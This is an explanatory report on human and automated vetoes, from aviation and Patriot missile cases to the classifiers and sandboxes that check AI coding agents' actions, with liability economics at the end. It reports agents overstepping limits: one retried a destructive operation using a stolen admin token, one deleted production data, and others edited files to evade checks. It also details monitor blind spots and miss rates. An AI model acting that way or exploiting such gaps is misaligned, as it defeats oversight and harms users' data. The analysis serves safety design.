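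The KLM flight engineer had heard on the radio that the Pan Am aircraft would report when it was off the runway. He asked twice whether it was clear, and the captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". The KLM aircraft was still roughly ten seconds from the speed at which it was committed to taking off, so the crew could have stopped. Neither the engineer nor the first officer objected again, and the collision killed 583 people.

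The first officer's earlier objection had worked because it named a condition the captain knew he had to meet. The engineer phrased his doubt as a question, the captain answered it, and the engineer had no accepted way of stopping the take-off himself. Airlines later trained crews to speak up and captains to listen. Some also adopted a *two-challenge rule*: if a crew member challenges twice and gets no adequate response, that crew member takes over the controls.

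### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot system, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, has both of Sheridan and Verplank's middle levels. In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains that it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaking one object for another was much easier. Under the initial guidance, crews were not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

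Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled its equipment without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

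The Patriot crew had little information besides the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft were using. The British board of inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the computer was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

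After that accident, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. As Hawley describes it, batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare and did not realise that, with the computer in automatic mode, the order amounted to approval to fire. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

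Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that two of the 11 engagements by American units were errors, or 18%. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, or about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 flights. A crew could have watched friendly aircraft pass safely for weeks without seeing any reason to distrust the machine, even though it was much less reliable on the few occasions when it recommended firing.

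The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success, with all nine threatening ballistic missiles engaged. It blamed the shootdowns partly on identification equipment that had performed badly in many exercises, and partly on weak links between air-defence systems. It also found the "largely automatic" way of operating poorly suited to a sky with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and called for more operator oversight and control. Hawley notes that Army tests had already exposed the misclassification problem, but that operator training never covered it. An Army inquiry criticised that training for favouring "rote drills" over judgement.

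More human control created a risk of delay. The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units, took away their right to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues more generally that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably correct individual decisions. He wants people to set the balance between missed threats and mistaken attacks beforehand, then watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. The Tornado case partly supports him. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board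 thought they should have been much tighter and limited to the threat from Iraq. That fix would have changed the system's design rather than the crew's decision in the last minute. But Santoro's argument depends on the operator having no more information than the system. The British board's finding about the wider airspace picture suggests that better communications might have given this crew grounds to refuse.

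Friendly-fire accidents have continued. In December 2024 a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s. An investigation, described in *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), again found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

### Experiments with a machine that is sometimes wrong

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft and respond to events on its gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced the events. The researchers told them that the gauges were always reliable but the aid could fail. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. Missing a problem that the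 machine did not flag and following a wrong recommendation are the two standard forms of *automation bias*.

Expertise helps, but less than one might expect. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
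|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Two years later, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, to two groups. Both groups worked through six cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group got sound advice in every case, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

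People are also less willing to reject a machine's answer when rejecting it means extra work. In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check an AI's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect. A form that requires a written reason for "Reject" but not for "Approve" creates the same incentive to accept.

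Letting reviewers investigate more doesn't necessarily help either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". None of the methods tested for supporting reviewers helped overall, although arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. In the second study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A reanalysis of earlier, more encouraging experiments suggested that they succeeded partly because the human judges had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

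People can trust machines too much, but they also overrule machines that are right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice were more accurate than those who didn't, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) also found that, on average across 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat the people alone when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

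Most of this evidence comes from controlled tasks invented by researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, criticises the field for relying on such tasks and on high-level theory while learning little about what overseers do at work. A student in a simulator has no career at stake and can't phone a colleague, so real oversight could be better or worse than these error rates suggest.

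### When people do catch the machine

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so staff had been seeing wrong scores without knowing it. The researchers recalculated the scores, compared them with the staff's decisions, and found that staff followed the tool less often when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

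Besides the score, the staff had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. In the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if staff had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9 points with staff making the decisions. Neither result proves that every override was correct, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a child after the opposite decision.

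Judges vary in how well they override algorithms. *Man and machine* reports that judges shown the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA followed them 70% of the time. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, many of them no better than chance, while the other 10% did better. These more successful judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. If every judge has the same power to override, some vetoes will be good and many will be poor, and a court would need to check afterwards whose overrides turned out well.

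On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and imperfect, and ground radar had detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

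### What a working human veto requires

For a person to stop a harmful action, four things have to happen in turn. The person has to examine the proposal, recognise the danger and say no, and the "no" has to take effect in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have, the veto stops

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of harmful actions. Improving three of the steps achieves little if the fourth usually fails, as the Tenerife engineer's doubt did once he had raised it.

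To recognize a harmful proposal, a reviewer needs information independent of the machine. Suppose 5% of a machine's proposals are harmful, and the reviewer sees only the proposals, which all look equally plausible. However attentive the reviewer is, they can't tell which ones are harmful. An action is worth blocking when its probability of harm exceeds $C/(C+H)$, so the reviewer should block every proposal if 5% is above that threshold and otherwise approve them all.

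Now give the reviewer a separate clue, such as a phone call to the customer, that raises a concern about 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones. The probability of harm is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

when the clue raises a concern, and about 1% when it does not. If the threshold is 10%, the reviewer can block only the proposals that raise a concern, stopping four fifths of the harmful ones and letting nine tenths of the harmless ones through. An explanation written by the machine that made the proposal is a much weaker clue, because the same mistake may shape both.

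The reviewer also needs *enough time and few enough requests*. The time has to cover fetching the outside information as well as reading the screen. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can do 96 in an eight-hour day. A system that sends 960 leaves 30 seconds for each. Harms are also harder to spot when they are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. An automatic filter that passes only doubtful cases to a person helps by reducing the number of requests and raising the share that deserve a "no". Airports also insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and lets airports measure how many the screeners miss.

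Operators tend to become less competent as the machine takes over the ordinary work. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not automate. Operators then face the hardest cases with little practice. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres may be an example of this decline. Doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before AI was introduced to help with the task, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so factors other than AI use may have contributed. Hawley saw a related problem in Patriot missile crews, who rotated out of their jobs before they became truly proficient. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

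A reviewer needs the authority to stop an action without first persuading the person who wants it. The missile officer and the Toyota worker have that authority, but the Tenerife engineer and the Thiokol engineers did not. It must be equally clear what counts as approval, so that nobody can approve a missile launch just by asking for a launcher to be made ready.

Finally, people need *protection from reprisal*, because a false veto is visible at once, while a harm they prevent may never be known. Boisjoly said colleagues shunned him after he testified about Challenger, and Petrov was reprimanded for failing to keep his log during the alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenger's pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead, and would keep challengers' names out of any public record. They also want organisations to test the power to stop under independent observation,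 and to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they think is a better indicator of control than the number of stops.

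## How are vetoes built into AI agents that act through software?

The model inside an AI agent produces only text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. An ordinary program around the model then carries out the request and returns the result. A fixed rule, a person or a second AI model can veto any tool call before the program runs it.

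### Rules, sandboxes, prompts and second models

A *permission rule* compares the text of a tool call with a pattern, such as any command that starts with "git push". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write deny rules that block matching calls outright. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply in every mode, including one that switches off almost all other checks.

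An agent can't get past such a block by trying again. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports tests of four coding agents. One agent attempted a destructive operation seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and a fixed gate refused it each time. Attempts like this were rare. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs with no gate and neutral instructions.

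Most of what developers want to forbid can't be expressed as a pattern for a rule to match. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the instructions, and human annotators' labels suggested a lower share. A rule can stop a named command or protect a named folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because the patterns aren't matched against the content the agent is saving.

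A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, so nobody has to judge the command. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit one designated folder and run commands there without network access. The sandbox doesn't stop Codex from doing harm inside that folder, such as deleting the only copy of a project. Much ordinary work needs the network or the rest of the machine, and somebody has to configure each exception.

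Claude Code's manual mode asks a person before most edits, commands and network requests. These actions are blocked unless the person approves them, so the veto fails if approval becomes a habit. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and in August it reported 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it comes once and describes the work in terms they care about.

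Frequent prompts also drive people to remove the veto. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules pre-approving some shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run anything it could write in Python or a similar language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among Codex users at OpenAI. One user had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

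A second AI model can hold the veto instead of a person. It can apply an instruction such as "never commit secrets", which a pattern-matching rule can't, and it doesn't get tired. But it can make mistakes, and someone may be able to trick it.

### How Claude Code's automatic mode decides

Anthropic released *auto mode* in March 2026 as a research preview for some customers and began making it the default in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual mode is still the starting mode for unattended scripted runs, and for sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

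With a few exceptions, auto mode handles each tool call in this order:

1. The program applies the user's own rules. A deny rule stops the call and a narrow allow rule lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip the check.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead unchecked, except for edits to certain protected files. Anthropic's reason is that users can review edits afterwards with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project.
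3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a second Claude model that decides whether to block the call.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a single yes-or-no answer. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

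The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the results keeps out any *prompt injection* they contain, which is an instruction planted in a file or web page to hijack an AI model. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger's server and the agent tries to, the classifier can still recognise that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never reads the file. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look suspicious.

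The classifier can't check some actions because so much is withheld from it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions. Giving it only the tool calls led to the fewest missed vetoes, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that the program collects itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes and whether the agent is about to send code to a public site.

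A user's request authorises only what it specifies. Asking the agent to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't permit it to delete a batch of them. Permission to "force-push", or overwrite a branch's history, applies only if the user also names the branch. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But the program condenses long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

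After a veto, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions. In the March design, a run with nobody present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action, which gives a persistent agent more attempts. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

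### What the error rates mean in use

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | False vetoes, real traffic | Missed vetoes, real overreaching actions | Missed vetoes, generated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
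| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false vetoes but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% figure is based on only nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

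Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 are safe.

| Out of 100,000 actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Safe actions blocked | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, five out of six blocked actions are harmless. This is tolerable because the agent handles most of these false vetoes itself, usually by trying a different approach. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 400 false vetoes for every eight correct ones.

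The second stage adds about ten missed vetoes but removes some 8,090 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed veto does less harm than about 780 false ones. An overwritten branch may well do less harm than 780 retries, but losing a company's production database would do far more, so the stricter first stage looks better for such actions. If it were used alone for every action, though, it would block 8.5% of safe ones, reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 of them, and start prompting the user again. With both stages, this takes about 5,000 safe actions. Because people bypass systems that raise many false alarms, OpenAI made a similar choice for its automatic code reviewer and accepted that it would find slightly fewer problems.

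The example combines rates from different samples, so it doesn't describe any real group of users. The false-veto rate comes from everyday work at Anthropic, while the 52 overreaching actions come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. The 52 don't include harmful actions that nobody noticed. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

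For the August report, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

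The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that one side blocked and the other allowed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so a person who just clicks through prompts is a poor backup for the classifier.

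The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Developers working on their own projects might do better, since they know which database is live and would suffer from losing it, or they might do worse after approving thousands of harmless commands. The dangerous commands were recognisable from their text, which suits a classifier that reads text. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the people or the classifier refused. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still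 missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for risky production changes, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

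### Checks at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Auto-review* relies much more on the sandbox. Codex works freely inside it, and a second model reviews only requests to go outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person.

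The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreaching. That is close to the 89% in Anthropic's trial, but the two test sets have nothing in common. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also don't offer it as a defence against a *scheming* model, one that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

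According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can overrule a refusal, but only for one attempt at that exact action. The reviewer checks that attempt too and can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click through websites for the user. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each proposed action against the user's goal and vetoes any that don't match. Google describes the critic as isolated and gives it only metadata about the action, so that hostile text on a web page can't reach it. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The browser asks the user to confirm purchases, messages, password-manager sign-ins and visits to banking or medical sites, according to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*.

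| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most commands and network requests, but not ordinary edits to project files | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each action the agent plans |
| What it receives | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | Metadata about the proposed action |
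| When a person steps in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When Codex finds no safer route, or after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Before certain sensitive steps |

The designs differ most in how much the checker may read. Codex's reviewer can use a tool result to work out what a command is for, but an attacker can plant text in that result. Claude Code's classifier and Chrome's critic see less of this context, to protect against planted text.

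Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode accounts for little of the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without it. Auto-review made more difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

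Model-based vetoes are also spreading to code review, where a change needs approval before it enters a shared project. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from PyTorch's maintainers. Meta's internal system automatically approves low-risk changes that pass safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar arrangements in which people still review the risky changes.

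### When the agent and the checker miss the same danger

The agent at PocketOS met none of these checks before it deleted the company's production data. Its request to Railway contained a token and the deletion command, but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's system treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script. A sandbox without network access would have blocked the request. Claude Code's current block rules also cover searching for spare credentials and deleting stored resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But neither a classifier nor a person could have told from the request alone that the volume held live customer data.

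In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. For example, "make clean && make", a common command for rebuilding a program, runs whatever instructions are in the project's build file, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers created 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

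With no check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did. Making the checker stricter doesn't solve this, because the dangerous command and its harmless twin look the same. One checker that read the whole conversation cut the rate of harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

Wu and colleagues' solution, *Caper*, runs the command before deciding whether to allow its effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off and records what changed. A second model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the harmful share from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2% of the harmless twins.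 Caper checks the state that actually results from a command, whereas a Simplex monitor predicts it.

Caper works only while the effects stay in the workspace. It couldn't have tried out the deletion at Railway, because that data was on another company's servers, but it would have blocked the outgoing request and reported the attempt. A malicious tool might also detect the trial run and act harmlessly until it ends, and the tests didn't include this kind of attack.

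A checker can also miss a dangerous action that never reaches it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an early version of auto mode 128 deliberately vague requests, such as one to clear out stale jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent made 253 changes, 36.8% of them by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored data was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the data. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe changes overall and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

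The agent and its checker often come from the same family of models, so they may misunderstand a request in the same way. Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Codex's reviewer is also a Codex agent. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of code reviews on GitHub in which AI reviewers from the same product as the code's author left fewer comments than those from other products. This is only weak evidence that they miss the same problems, because they could also have left fewer unnecessary comments.

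A checker's mistake can stop an agent from fixing a problem. Willison (2026) described a researcher's attack in which auto mode let malicious software start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He concluded that people should run unattended agents only in sandboxes, with limited network access and no access to passwords.

### Which changes people should still approve

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of the customers it presents as satisfied users of auto mode keep a veto over actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid recursive deletion because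 it can remove a folder and everything in it. One of them also reviews comments on colleagues' code before Claude posts them, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages.

The trial's result may not apply here, because the testers who stopped so few dangerous commands were approving a stream of commands in an unfamiliar project. An engineer who deliberately switches to manual mode before changing a live database expects danger and knows what the database is for, though nobody has shown how much better such an engineer does. The experiments on automation bias suggest that expertise alone won't be enough, so the prompt should also state which system the command will change and whether anyone can undo it.

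Limiting manual review to these actions also makes it practical. At five minutes each, checking 100,000 commands would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. If 200 of the commands touch production systems, checking only those would take about 17 hours.

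## What can accountability after the event achieve, and where does it fall short?

If a person reviews only the 200 commands that touch production systems, the other 99,800 run with at most an automatic check. Once one of those has caused harm, it is too late for a veto, but the victim can still claim compensation and an investigator can find out what happened.

Investigators have facts that no veto holder had at the time. At Salem, while examining a failed shutdown, they found an earlier failure in the plant's records that nobody had noticed. The changes made after an investigation can also protect people from later accidents. Congress required an automatic veto on trains after the Chatsworth collision, and Citigroup added the hard block it had lacked soon after the mistaken trade.

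Accountability can also reach actions that nobody thought to check. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The victims can sue even if the system had no veto point for those actions. They may not win, because current law in Rhode Island, for instance, would require them to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a person would be a civil wrong and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

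### Liability compared with rules set beforehand

Liability prevents accidents only by making people expect to pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules that apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Which one controls a risk better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

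Suppose a firm spends $x$ on care, which leaves a probability $p(x)$ of an accident that does harm $h$. Society does best when $x + p(x)h$ is as small as possible. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so it minimises the same sum and takes the right amount of care without anyone telling it how much that is. Under *negligence*, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that negligence can lead to the same level of care, but that the court then has to work out what the right level was and what the firm did. Under strict liability, the court only has to observe the harm.

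This changes if the firm has limited assets, $y$, or if the probability of a lawsuit, $q$, is less than one. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the firm then minimises

$$x + p(x)\,q\min\{h, y\}$$

If a firm has assets $y$ and would face a lawsuit with probability $q$ after causing harm $h$, it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $q\min\{h, y\}$. For example, a firm with $1 billion in assets and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit treats a $20 billion disaster as a $500 million one.

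People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability over rules set in advance. In one of Shavell's examples, somebody felling a tree in the back garden knows much better than any agency whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Likewise, AI developers know their models better than a regulator does, and a hospital knows its own patients. But a regulator sometimes knows things that firms don't, for example if it receives incident reports from every hospital that uses a system. When Shavell adds this possibility to his model, rules do better than liability if the danger is much greater than the firms believe.

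In the model, the regulator also can't see each firm's circumstances, so it sets one general rule that is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. A veto on single actions partly avoids this problem, because its holder sees the particular dose or command. But the holder still depends on the information in the proposal, and the deletion request at PocketOS didn't show that live data was at stake.

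Lawsuits are likely after a train collision because there are obvious victims and a record of which trains were involved. Harm from AI can be much harder to trace. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes opaque systems that combine the work of several companies, sometimes in different countries, so that victims struggle to prove who caused the harm. If only a quarter of injurers ever have to pay, a court can in principle restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by four, but this still requires someone to sue, which a veto does not.

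Liability costs nothing to administer until somebody is harmed, whereas an agency has to enforce its rules all the time. But each claim is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal costs and the litigants' time come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and he argues that ordinary insurance would be a better way to compensate victims if liability didn't also prevent accidents. Some harms are too small to be worth a lawsuit, even when a precaution costing a hundredth as much would have prevented them.

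A veto on single actions requires a check of every action, dangerous or not. That is impractical if a person has to check every command, but an automatic check can add very little burden, apart from the safe actions it blocks by mistake.

### A firm that can't pay

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution costing $5 million a year, perhaps a hard block on the most dangerous commands, would eliminate the risk. The expected harm is $20 billion divided by 1,000, or $20 million a year, so the precaution is worth four times what it costs.

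The firm running the system is worth $1 billion, which is the most it can lose. To its owners, the precaution is worth only $1 billion divided by 1,000, or $1 million a year. If they care only about money, they won't spend $5 million on it. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Liability therefore deters it too little.

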